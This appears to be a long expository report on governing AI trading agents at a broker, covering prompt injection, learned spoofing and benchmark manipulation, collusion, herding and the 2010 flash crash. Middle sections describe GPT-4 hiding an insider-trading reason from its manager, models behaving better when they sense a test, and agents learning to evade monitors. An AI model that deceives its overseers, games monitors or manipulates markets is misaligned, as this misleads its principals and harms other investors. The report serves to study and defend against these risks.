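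The broker can reduce the risk by comparing prices from two independent feeds and recording where all its training data came from. If some of the data later looks suspicious, engineers can remove it and retrain the system. They should also test every new version on order-book situations that outsiders cannot influence.

Injected instructions are a danger for language models, which can treat text they are supposed to analyse as a command. A press release, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to buy the company's shares. The fund's execution agent takes only numbers as input, but the broker might later add a language model that processes news.

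In one of FMSB's examples, a firm uses language models only to turn news into a signal, several steps away from any trade. The firm does this because the models are slow, but it also improves security. If the ordinary code accepts only a number between −1 and 1 from the model, an injected instruction can at worst push that number to one end of the range.

Restricting access to trading systems also helps limit the damage. RTS 6 requires firms to simulate cyber-attacks every year and limit how many people have critical access to their trading systems. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, thinks autonomous agents may need similar measures, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can use.

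Because of the trading limits, even an attacker who took over the agent completely, but not the gateway, couldn't make the fund pay more than €50.50 a share.

### What limits miss

An agent can do harm through many orders that are each within the limits. If a fault makes it pay two cents too much for every share, no control triggers, and only the cost comparison over many orders would reveal the problem. Limits on price and size also don't show whether a series of permitted orders is manipulating the market.

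A fault can also affect many clients at once. If the broker runs 40 copies of the agent and a bad update affects them all, each could buy €2 million before reaching its own cap, for a total of €80 million. The broker therefore needs a combined limit for all its agents, which is why RTS 6 and the American rule both cover the firm's total exposure. A limit at one firm can't prevent the instability that may follow when many firms' agents react in the same way.

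Stopping an algorithm can also do damage. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, because a market maker that suddenly withdraws its offers makes trading harder for everyone else. If a false alarm stopped the pension fund's agent two hours before the close, the fund would still have about 118,000 shares to buy, and a 30-cent rise in the share price by the next morning would add about €35,000 to their cost. That is more than the €20,000 the fund lost in the example where the cap worked and the price fell by 1%.

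A very tight cap can cost the fund more than it saves. The broker should test proposed caps on its past orders to see how often each would have stopped an agent that was working correctly. The fallback algorithm needs its own connection to the gateway, and it should start only after a person has confirmed how many shares the fund already owns and that no old orders remain open.

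## Testing whether a trader learns to manipulate or deceive

An agent can keep every order within its limits and still mislead other traders with the pattern of its orders. Spoofing works this way, and an agent rewarded only for profit or low cost can discover it by trial and error.

### How an agent finds spoofing

Suppose the pension fund's agent may place sell orders as well as buy orders. The best offer to buy is €49.99 and the best offer to sell is €50.01. During training the agent tries actions at random, and one of them is an offer to sell 40,000 shares at €50.04. Other traders in the simulation see heavy supply in the order book and lower their prices, until someone offers shares at €49.99. The agent buys 5,000 of them, saving €100 at two cents a share, and cancels its sell order.

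A common training method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the reward that each action will eventually bring and corrects it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward now + best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The sell order earns nothing itself, but it leads to a situation worth €100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the order's estimated value rises from zero to €10 after one attempt, €19 after two and about €65 after ten. The agent will soon place such an order whenever it is about to buy, and the formula has no term for whether the order misled anyone.

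AFM calls this "specification gaming", meaning a program meets the stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. Its example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

The mandate's ban on selling rules out this trick for the fund's agent, but not the sudden withdrawal of large buy orders.

### From programmed tricks to discovered ones

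Early experiments gave the agent manipulative actions to choose from. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled manipulation as a reinforcement-learning problem. They defined the honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing and "pinging" (sending small orders to detect hidden ones), so the agent only had to learn when each was profitable. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta went further with a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by selection and random variation. In an artificial market with trend-following traders, the algorithm learned on its own to push the price up and then sell to them.

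Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, presented testable conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, and found that conditions on Nasdaq were conducive to this. The finding doesn't mean that any algorithm has learned to spoof there, and FMSB knew of no actual case.

Manipulation can also work through completed trades. Large orders usually move the price less per share than small ones, which a trader can exploit. Suppose an order moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size in thousands of shares, and trades at the midpoint of the old and new prices. A trader who buys 16,000 shares in sixteen orders of 1,000 pushes the price up by 16 cents and pays 8 cents above the starting price on average. Selling all 16,000 in one order pushes the price down by only 4 cents, so the shares sell for 14 cents above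 the starting price. The profit is 6 cents a share, or €960 before fees and the spread. If the price moved in proportion to order size, the profit would be zero.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find manipulative strategies without knowing how prices respond to its trades. The agent had 21 trading steps and had to begin and end with no shares, so it could earn an expected profit only by moving the price. When volatility was moderate, it found profitable manipulation from limited data and did better than a conventional method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate the numbers in it. The conventional method did better when volatility was low, and neither found the opportunity when volatility was high.

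Their simulated market made manipulation unusually easy, because an order ten times as large permanently moved the price only about 26% more. The shape of this response seems to matter a great deal. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, 2026) links the emergence of manipulation cycles to a square-root response. The volatility result is more useful to a tester, because an agent that behaves well in a turbulent simulation may have been unable to detect the opportunity to manipulate through the noise. The tests therefore need calm markets too.

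A trader that can publish text can also use it to mislead. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a reinforcement-learning trader in a simulated market controlled a language model that wrote social media posts, and the trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of the posts. An execution agent does not need to publish anything, so the broker should not give it that ability.

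### Losing on the trades and winning on the benchmark

Many financial contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published figure such as a share's average price over the day. Someone who holds enough of these contracts can make trades that lose money and still profit overall, if those trades move the benchmark. In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman examine what happens when a reinforcement-learning agent is in this position.

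The market model comes from *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019). Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single security over 10,000 time steps. The security is worth about 100,000 on average, in the model's units. Each trader arrives about 50 times, and each time it gets an imprecise estimate of the security's value, cancels any old order and offers to buy or sell one unit. The ordinary traders set their prices at random within a range around their own valuations. The benchmark is the average price of all trades, weighted by volume.

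The manipulator can hold at most ten units of the security, but it has a stake of 40 units in the benchmark. In some runs the stake pays if the benchmark rises, and in others it pays if the benchmark falls. In the 2019 version, the manipulator followed a simple rule and chose how far to shift its order prices in the profitable direction: 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader could gain by changing strategy. In every market setting, they found one where the manipulator chose 2,500, or 2.5% of the security's average value.

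This is profitable because of the size of the stake. If the manipulator overpays by 2,500 on each of ten units, it loses 25,000. It recovers that loss on the 40 units if the benchmark rises by 625, or about 0.6%.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning. As before, the manipulator earned less in the market but more than made up for it on the benchmark. The ordinary traders gained because the manipulator traded with them at prices that were bad for itself. People outside the market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contracts lost.

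A surveillance team therefore can't wait for complaints, since the manipulator's trading partners have no reason to make any. It has to check the firm's benchmark contracts alongside its orders. The pension fund in this example holds no such contracts, but its broker might. If the agent's reward were the broker's total profit, the agent could learn to use the fund's purchase to push up a closing price from which the broker gains.

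The model is small, and its ordinary traders never learn to recognise the manipulator. Because there are only eleven traders, the manipulator places about 9% of all orders, which would be a large share in a real market. But the mandate lets the fund's agent account for up to 10% of trading without asking, so that share is realistic for an order like this one.

### A language model that hid its reason for trading

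A language model can also deceive the firm that uses it. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an invented firm. The model's manager wrote that the firm badly needed a better quarter, and the model searched for promising trades but found none. A fellow trader then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

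GPT-4 traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time. In roughly nine out of ten of those cases, it gave the manager a false reason, such as market trends, although its private notes showed that it had used the tip. It usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly. It traded on the tip most often when the chance of discovery was low and the possible gain was high. Instructions against illegal trading made the behaviour much rarer but did not reliably eliminate it.

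The researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so these figures don't show how often a model would do this at a real firm. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond GPT-4. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to play the head of a financial firm who could secretly use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how willing they were, and expected profit and regulation affected their choices.

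Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used the insider-trading scenario with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from the model's internal activity. Across their tests, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. A broker that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity.

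Training can also reduce deception. Schoen and colleagues (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025) cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of test scenarios, most of them unrelated to trading. But the models sometimes recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

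The practical remedy for a broker is to produce client reports from order records, never from the trader's own description of its trades. If a language model does explain a trade, staff can compare the explanation with the information the model had at the time. They should investigate if the explanation omits a tip that was in the input.

### Why a penalty may not be enough

The obvious remedy for manipulation is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever a monitor detects it. Suppose one manipulation gains €5,000 and the monitor catches it 5% of the time. The expected cost of a penalty is then 5% of its size:

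0.05 × €100,000 = €5,000

Manipulation remains worthwhile for the agent if the penalty is below €100,000. With a penalty of €50,000, the agent still gains an average of €2,500 each time it manipulates. If it finds a variant that the monitor catches only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed €500,000 to make that variant unprofitable.

A very large penalty may also discourage honest cancellations. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest cancellation in 1,000, a €100,000 penalty makes each honest cancellation cost €100 on average. The agent saves the same amount by buying 5,000 shares two cents cheaper, so it may learn to leave outdated orders in the book. The agent also learns slowly from rare penalties. If it manipulates 20 times, it has a 36% chance of never being penalized.

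A penalty also teaches the agent to avoid whatever the monitor detects, which may not be the same as manipulation. Engineers can see every order in a simulator, but they still have to define which cancellations were deceptive, and the agent will find the gaps in their definition.

Forbidding an action avoids the calculation. If the gateway rejects every sell order from the fund's agent, no gain can make selling worthwhile. The broker could also cap the agent's open orders at 10,000 shares, so that withdrawing them all would give other traders little information. It could require each order to stay in the book for at least two seconds unless the price moves, though an honest agent sometimes has good reason to cancel sooner. All these rules cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

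Independent surveillance can find patterns that nobody listed, including patterns across several of the firm's accounts. But it usually finds them after the trades are done, when other people have already lost money. The broker should keep surveillance alerts out of the agent's reward, or training will reward the agent for evading detection.

The bans should be the main safeguard against manipulation or deception by the fund's agent, because it needs only a few kinds of action to buy shares. A market maker must quote on both sides and constantly cancel orders, so its owner has to rely much more on testing and surveillance.

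### What retraining can undo

AFM warned in April 2026 that harmful behaviour may persist even when the agent's objective includes integrity constraints, and that later training can erode earlier safeguards. If an agent learned caution from penalties, that caution is stored in the same network weights as its trading skill, and retraining adjusts those weights to improve recent results. If the new training data contain few penalties, little will preserve the caution. Retraining doesn't weaken a ban at the gateway, because it changes only the agent's weights.

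AFM's study is exploratory and does not measure how quickly safeguards erode in trading agents, but AFM sensibly recommends that firms be able to show that the constraints still work after deployment and after retraining. It also recommends that firms document model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. It advises regulators to watch how models behave in live trading rather than rely on the presence of built-in constraints.

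### A test for manipulation

The broker can test the agent in the following way:

1. Build a simulated market whose traders respond to the order book. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, used some traders who ignored the book and others who predicted prices from it. Spoofing works by misleading traders of the second kind, and a replay of recorded prices contains none who can react.
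2. Vary the conditions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was substantially less profitable in highly liquid simulated markets, so a test using only heavily traded shares would understate the risk. The simulations should also include calm and volatile days.
3. Put a simple programmed spoofer into the market. If it gains nothing, the simulation can't reveal spoofing and the engineers must fix it before testing the agent.
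4. Let the agent complete the fund's purchase, then rerun the same day with the same random events, leaving out every order that the agent cancelled before it traded. If some shares remain unbought in the rerun, buy them at the market price.
5. Compare the cost of the two runs over several hundred simulated days, and do the same for a fixed-schedule algorithm known to be honest.
6. Repeat everything after each retraining, with the same pass mark and some market conditions that the developers haven't seen.

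The comparison works because cancelled orders that never traded affect the result mainly through what other traders saw. An honest buyer's waiting orders reveal its demand, so leaving out the cancelled ones should make the purchase slightly cheaper or change nothing. If the purchase becomes more expensive, the cancelled orders were probably helping by misleading others. The honest algorithm's result shows how much of the difference comes from the method itself, such as buying leftover shares at the market price.

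Suppose that over 400 simulated days the purchase costs €1,500 more on average without the cancelled orders, after subtracting the honest algorithm's result, and that this difference has a standard deviation of €6,000. The standard error is €6,000 ÷ √400 = €300, so the effect is five standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance. The broker could hardly detect it in live trading, because it is only 0.6 basis points of the order and the noise is 60 basis points per order. By the earlier formula, the broker would need about 157,000 orders on each side.

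Engineers should then look at the orders behind any difference. Large orders that the agent repeatedly withdraws just before or after buying suggest deception. A trader that detects someone else's large order and lawfully trades ahead of it would pass this test, since it misleads nobody. Several agents that together keep prices high might also pass, because each one's orders can be genuine.

A failed test gives the approver a clear reason to refuse the agent. A pass is weaker evidence, because real traders may react differently from simulated ones. If the agent is a language model, the broker should also test it in situations like the 2023 insider tip and make the test look as much like ordinary work as possible.

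### Laws that depend on intent

Spoofing is usually defined by the trader's intent. US futures law prohibits placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main anti-fraud provision for shares, requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, although many courts accept recklessness. Ropes & Gray (2026) say that proving this intent is a key difficulty for regulators when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

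Prosecutors had such proof against Michael Coscia, who in 2015 became the first person convicted under the American spoofing ban. He too had used a program, but he had told a programmer what he wanted, and the programmer testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy. If an agent learns to spoof because it is rewarded for low cost, no such conversation exists. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joe Hall observes that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market.

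Misconduct by AI agents is hardest to address under criminal law. American enforcement authorities have said their existing powers are adequate, but Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, doubt it. They expect prosecutors and courts to struggle to find a person or company criminally culpable for what an AI agent did.

The European rules depend less on intent. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers transactions, orders and "any other behaviour" that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore fine a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead, though the firm can defend itself by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Member states need not treat serious market manipulation as a crime unless it is intentional. AFM suggests that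 "any other behaviour" may need reinterpreting to clearly cover poisoned data and misinformation aimed at trading models.

Some difficulties remain under Europe's approach. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti and Stiehl summarise their work with Wolf-Georg Ringe, which argues that the legal concepts of intent and causation can both fail when nobody can fully explain or predict an algorithm's behaviour. They draw guiding principles for reform from what regulators around the world have tried. In a related paper on the AI life cycle, the three propose matching the rules to the risks of particular AI methods, so that much of the work happens before any offence occurs.

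Liability for recklessness would be a better reform than holding a firm liable whenever its cancelled orders move the price, regardless of intent. The broader rule would force market makers to quote less, because they cancel most of their orders for honest reasons. A broker that releases an agent after seeing it profit from cancelled orders in a simulation knows the risk it is taking, and the test results are evidence of that knowledge. But a broker that never ran the test could plead ignorance, so a recklessness rule would reward carelessness unless the law also made the test compulsory.

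## Harm from many traders acting at once

Traders can harm a market together even when each of them would pass a test for manipulation. If forty brokers each run a well-behaved buying agent and all forty stop in the same minute, sellers find nobody to trade with. The principle of non-maleficence tells each broker not to cause harm, but it gives little guidance when each broker's action would have been harmless by itself.

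### Svetlova's case against judging one system at a time

Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, argues that AI ethics has neglected systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system. Ethicists usually ask whether an algorithm is biased, whether it protects privacy and who answers for a malfunction. These questions all concern a single system and an identifiable group of people. Systemic risk can build up when nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses anything, and its victims may be far from the market. In one example she cites, a crash in New York and London hurts a Spanish farmer who has never invested in shares.

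Ethicists usually hold people responsible for a harm if they intended it, knew they were contributing to it or could control it. When many automated traders together cause a market crash, an engineer at one broker may meet none of these conditions. Floridi, whose committee drew up the five principles, has used the term "faultless responsibility" for such cases, in which many morally neutral actions add up to a bad result.

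Svetlova proposes judging the ethics of the relations between traders, and asking what each firm could reasonably have known. Because no firm can see its rivals' algorithms, she would have an intermediary, such as a professional association, study how they interact. The intermediary would identify which algorithms tend to copy each other, collude or herd. It would also state openly what nobody can know, and consult the public as well as the industry.

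Her paper is conceptual, and she treats the ways AI might add to systemic risk as hypotheses to be tested against data. She also leaves open what a broker should do before the intermediary exists. A reasonable reading is that the broker is responsible for collective harm it could have discovered with reasonable effort. Simulations have since made it possible for brokers to discover more of that harm.

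### A simulated market with two speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market in which learning programs could either compete or hold back. Each period runs as follows:

1. A new short-lived asset appears, with a random value. Two speculators know the value, and each chooses how much to buy or sell.
2. Noise traders, whose orders have nothing to do with the value, add a random amount.
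3. A market maker sees only the total order and sets a price.
4. Investors who ignore news about the value buy if the price is below its usual level and sell if it is above. The asset then expires, and each speculator earns the difference between value and price on every unit.

The speculators reduce each other's profits, because every unit they buy raises the price. Suppose the asset is worth €12 more than usual and each unit ordered raises the price by one cent. If both order 400 units, the price rises by €8 and each earns €1,600. Neither could do better by changing its own order, so this is the competitive benchmark. If both order only 300, the price rises by €6 and each earns €1,800, the most they could earn as a cartel. But each has a reason to cheat, because a speculator that orders 450 while the other stays at 300 earns €2,025 and leaves its partner with €1,350.

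Dou and colleagues measure how far the programs get from competition towards a cartel:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competitors would earn 100, a cartel would earn 140 and the programs earn 128, the index is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7. The programs earn 70% of the extra profit a cartel would make. The index doesn't show how large that extra profit is. In the €12 example, a cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors, so an index of 0.7 would mean profits about 9% above the competitive level.

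The speculators used Q-learning, which an agent can also use to learn to spoof. Each program keeps a table with an estimate for every combination of situation and action. Here the situation is the last price, the last value and the current value, and the action is one of 15 order sizes.

After each trade it corrects one entry by the same formula as in the spoofing example, but first multiplies the best estimate for the next situation by 0.95, so later profits count for slightly less. The learning rate was 0.01. Suppose a large order has an estimate of 1,080, earns 60 and leads to a situation whose best estimate is 1,000. The order's estimate then falls to 1,080 + 0.01 × (60 + 950 − 1,080) = 1,079.3, because the order led to a less profitable situation than expected.

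The programs began by choosing orders at random and gradually moved to those with the highest estimates. They couldn't communicate or see each other's orders, and each pursued only its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran every version of the market 1,000 times, each time until no strategy had changed for a million periods.

### How the programs stopped competing

When there was little noise trading, the index was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The programs had learned a price trigger, placing small orders while the last price was moderate and large ones after a price had moved too far.

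The two programs settled on small orders without reasoning about each other. While they were choosing orders at random, large orders had the highest estimated earnings in every situation, so both programs went on to place them and earned little. This lowered their estimates for situations that follow an extreme price. Because a large order placed after a moderate price leads to an extreme price, the estimate for that order also kept falling, until it was below the old estimate for a small order. Once both programs had switched to small orders, they earned more and kept placing them.

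Several tests support this explanation. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order caused no reaction, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, it gained immediately, but both programs then traded aggressively and earned less. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the index dropped to zero. The trigger also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, speculators must trade so cautiously to hide what they know that prices reveal little about anyone's orders.

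With a thousand times as much noise, the index was high again, but a program that traded more was not punished. The cause was a bias in learning. Suppose a large order earns 100 on average and a small one 90. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for the large order to 80, the program stops using it and never corrects the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 120, the program keeps using the large order, and further results correct the error. Bad luck affects large orders most, so the programs gradually stop using them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Cutting the learning rate to 0.001, which makes each program average over more experience, reduced the index to roughly 0.1 or 0.2.

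The index was lower between these extremes. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes this middle range as free of collusion, although the paper's own index stays above zero there.

The speculators profited at other investors' expense. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 per period, and investors who ignore news lost about 108. The paper counts pension funds among these investors. Most of that loss would also occur under competition, since collusion raised profits by only about a tenth. But collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, which affects everyone who uses it.

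### Bubbles made by agents that plan

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises Dou's follow-up work with Goldstein and Ji, in which the speculators could also plan, meaning they anticipated how today's trades would shape later prices. The market included feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen. After good news, the speculators bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value. The feedback traders then bought too, and the speculators sold to them together.

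This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once a bubble is large, each planner wants to sell before the others do, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a defector. When feedback trading was strong, the programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. An agent can learn to manipulate prices on its own, but here the manipulation depended on several agents learning compatible strategies, so testing one agent by itself could miss it.

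### Is it collusion, and would it happen outside a simulation?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say their traders had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than competitors would when each could gain for a while by breaking away at the others' expense. The counterparties lose the same amount whatever this behaviour is called. The word matters mainly for enforcement, which has traditionally depended on evidence of communication or intent. Goldstein thinks that approach may have to change.

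FMSB discusses a similar case, in which two large dealers independently deploy reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices for mid-sized companies' bonds. The agents adjust their spreads with little human input. FMSB concludes that the risk of collusion is "in principle not different" from the risk with two human traders or two highly automated firms. The harm is the same, since a bond buyer overpays either way, but human traders find it hard to sustain collusion without talking, and their messages give investigators evidence.

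FMSB also expects coordination to depend on objectives that encourage it, but the programs in the experiments coordinated even though each was rewarded only for its own profit. FMSB's observation that nobody has yet seen such coordination in wholesale markets is better supported.

Experiments with other kinds of trader have produced similar results. In *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, Han (2022) found above-competitive profits among Q-learning market makers that had no memory and so could not punish anyone. He calls this cooperation rather than collusion. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) studies two learning execution agents. It also reports that critics attribute high algorithmic prices to simultaneous exploration and slow learning rather than strategy. This criticism fits Dou and colleagues' high-noise result well, but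 it does not fit the price triggers they found.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the pension fund's agent. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. In all ten training runs, both agents' costs were lower than the competitive benchmark, though higher than if both had sold at an even pace. The researchers then made one agent open with a trade from a schedule that would have lowered its costs against an opponent that didn't react. The opponent responded by selling faster from the second step to the fifth, which cost the deviating agent more than it had gained. Price noise was practically zero, so the result may not hold in an ordinary market. The result also complicates the ethics, because two agents that sell patiently may disturb the price less than two that race each other. Their clients' savings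 come partly from the buyers, but the calmer trading could benefit everyone.

Yang (2025), who discussed Dou and colleagues' paper at a workshop, doubted that real traders would train for so long, or under conditions that stayed the same. The fastest experiments took about 20 million periods, which is about two and a half years of trading at one trade a second for eight and a half hours a day. The slowest took 50 billion periods, or more than 6,000 years at the same rate. Firms can train agents much faster in simulators, but an agent trained there against copies of itself may learn to trade less aggressively before it meets a real rival.

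Goldstein answers that experiments on AI carry over better than experiments on people, because the programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is fair for Q-learning, though language models sometimes do recognise a test. Even an identical program, however, would face different rivals and a different market outside the laboratory. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that margins rose when competing stations adopted pricing algorithms. For securities, researchers lack data on which firms use which algorithms. A broker should therefore treat collusion as a possibility of unknown likelihood and test for it.

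### Traders that make the same mistake

Traders can also do harm together without gaining anything from it. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance each day of wrongly selling €2 million of a share. If their mistakes are independent, about five agents wrongly sell on an average day, and the chance that twenty or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 run the same model and misread the same news, none of them wrongly sells on 95% of days, and on the rest they sell €200 million at once.

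*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a market design able to withstand random traders may not withstand correlated ones. Gong likewise argues that the effect on the system depends less on the agents' intelligence than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. Svetlova gives the example of 16 March 2020, when leading share indices fell by 12% to 13%, a drop the economist Andrew Lo blamed on synchronised losses among AI models. But the pandemic also gave people good reason to sell, so the day is poor evidence that the models caused the drop.

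Experiments with language models suggest that they follow each other less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a laboratory test of herding using language models instead of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and seldom followed the crowd, although they did herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues found that models priced an asset close to its true value and produced smaller bubbles than people usually do. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

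The last finding is the most worrying because traders can herd without copying each other. Agents that never observe one another will still move together if they share a blind spot. A market of similar, mostly sensible agents could be calmer most of the time but do worse when they are all wrong at once.

The type of model also affects this risk. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund, where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language models identified the structure of the problem but held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. A regulator couldn't assume that a safeguard designed for one type would work for the other.

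### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes (Advisor Perspectives, opinion piece on AI trading) and then largely recovered. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. It begins with an execution algorithm that a fund manager used, starting at 2:32 p.m., to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

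High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The sudden price moves had already spread to individual shares. Many market makers' systems paused when they detected them, which was sensible for each firm but left few offers to buy or sell. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

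In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as the price fell. Their usual trading was enough to make the fall worse. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was active on the day of the crash, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but how much he contributed to the fall remains disputed.

None of this required learning, but it did involve a rule much like the one in the pension fund's mandate, which lets the agent buy up to 10% of market volume without asking. If five million shares trade in a day, the rule allows 14,700 shares in an average fifteen minutes. If other firms pass shares back and forth until volume is five times higher, the rule allows 73,500. The fund's other limits would stop the agent sooner, at about 40,000 shares under the €2 million cap or at a price of €50.50, whereas the seller's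 algorithm in 2010 did not take price into account.

### What one firm can do

The broker can test its agent against copies of itself in the simulated market it already uses to look for manipulation. Engineers can check for collusion by freezing the copies' usual trading schedule and training a new agent against it, as Koulouris and Campajola did. If the new agent trades much more cheaply, the copies were not competing as hard as they could. The engineers should then make one copy follow the new agent's strategy while the others are free to respond. If their response costs that copy more than it gained by switching, the agent has learned to punish deviation. The broker should repeat the test with other kinds of agent in the market, because real rivals won't all be copies.

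Engineers can check for herding by feeding every copy of the agent the same false price rise and adding up the orders. Suppose the broker runs 40 agents, and each one's net orders over fifteen minutes have a standard deviation of €100,000. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of their total is about €630,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, it rises to €1.4 million, and with 0.5, to €2.9 million. Even a weak correlation can more than double the variation in total orders, so the broker needs to measure correlation across the whole group.

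Different training data, methods and suppliers can lower that correlation. Changing only the random seed probably won't lower it much, since the agents would still learn from the same history. The broker must test and maintain several models, and some will perform worse than others. Using several models also does little to protect the market if rival brokers rent the same ones, so the broker should ask its suppliers how many other trading firms use each model.

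Firms' plans for leaving the market also matter. Svetlova quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, that firms that doubt their AI may all use their kill switches at once and then wait for each other before returning. A faulty agent should still stop immediately. If the agent is working but the market is disorderly, the broker could instead cut its buying to a quarter of the normal pace, within the fund's price limit. A market maker could offer fewer shares at a wider spread before withdrawing altogether. But no firm can be expected to keep buying for long while everyone else leaves.

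### What only venues and regulators can do

An exchange can pause trading for everyone so that no firm loses by waiting. The five-second halt in 2010 did this for futures. After the crash, US regulators introduced price bands for individual shares, with a pause if trading stays at the edge of a band. Exchanges need to coordinate their pauses, because orders can move from a paused exchange to one that is still open.

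Regulators can also see the orders of many firms together, which no broker can. They could look for the behaviour that price triggers produce, such as rival dealers all trading aggressively after one of them offers a better price, then returning to wide spreads. This pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove wrongdoing, because honest dealers also react to the same news. To judge the risk of herding, regulators would need to know which firms share models, data and suppliers. Advisor Perspectives recommends that regulators require information about agents' objectives, testing and limits. It also reports that the Bank for International Settlements has begun a project with European central banks to simulate markets with AI agents.

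The simulations should include the safeguards. Svetlova warns that rules written for individual firms can destabilise a market when many firms follow them. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level, can push the price down further and trigger more stop-loss orders. A regulator that approves each firm's stopping rule separately would miss this effect.

Her intermediary could share findings between firms that don't trust each other with their code. Professional associations are her leading candidates for this role, and FMSB already does some of this work. But its members have a stake in the findings, and the people most exposed to a crash, such as the Spanish farmer, are not among them. An intermediary would need members from outside the industry and access to regulators' trading data before anyone could rely on it to judge the market safe.

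## Fairness beyond what the law requires

A trader that neither manipulates nor colludes can still treat people unfairly. Thiebes and colleagues use "justice" in the ethical sense, so a broker cannot show that a strategy is just merely by showing that it is lawful.

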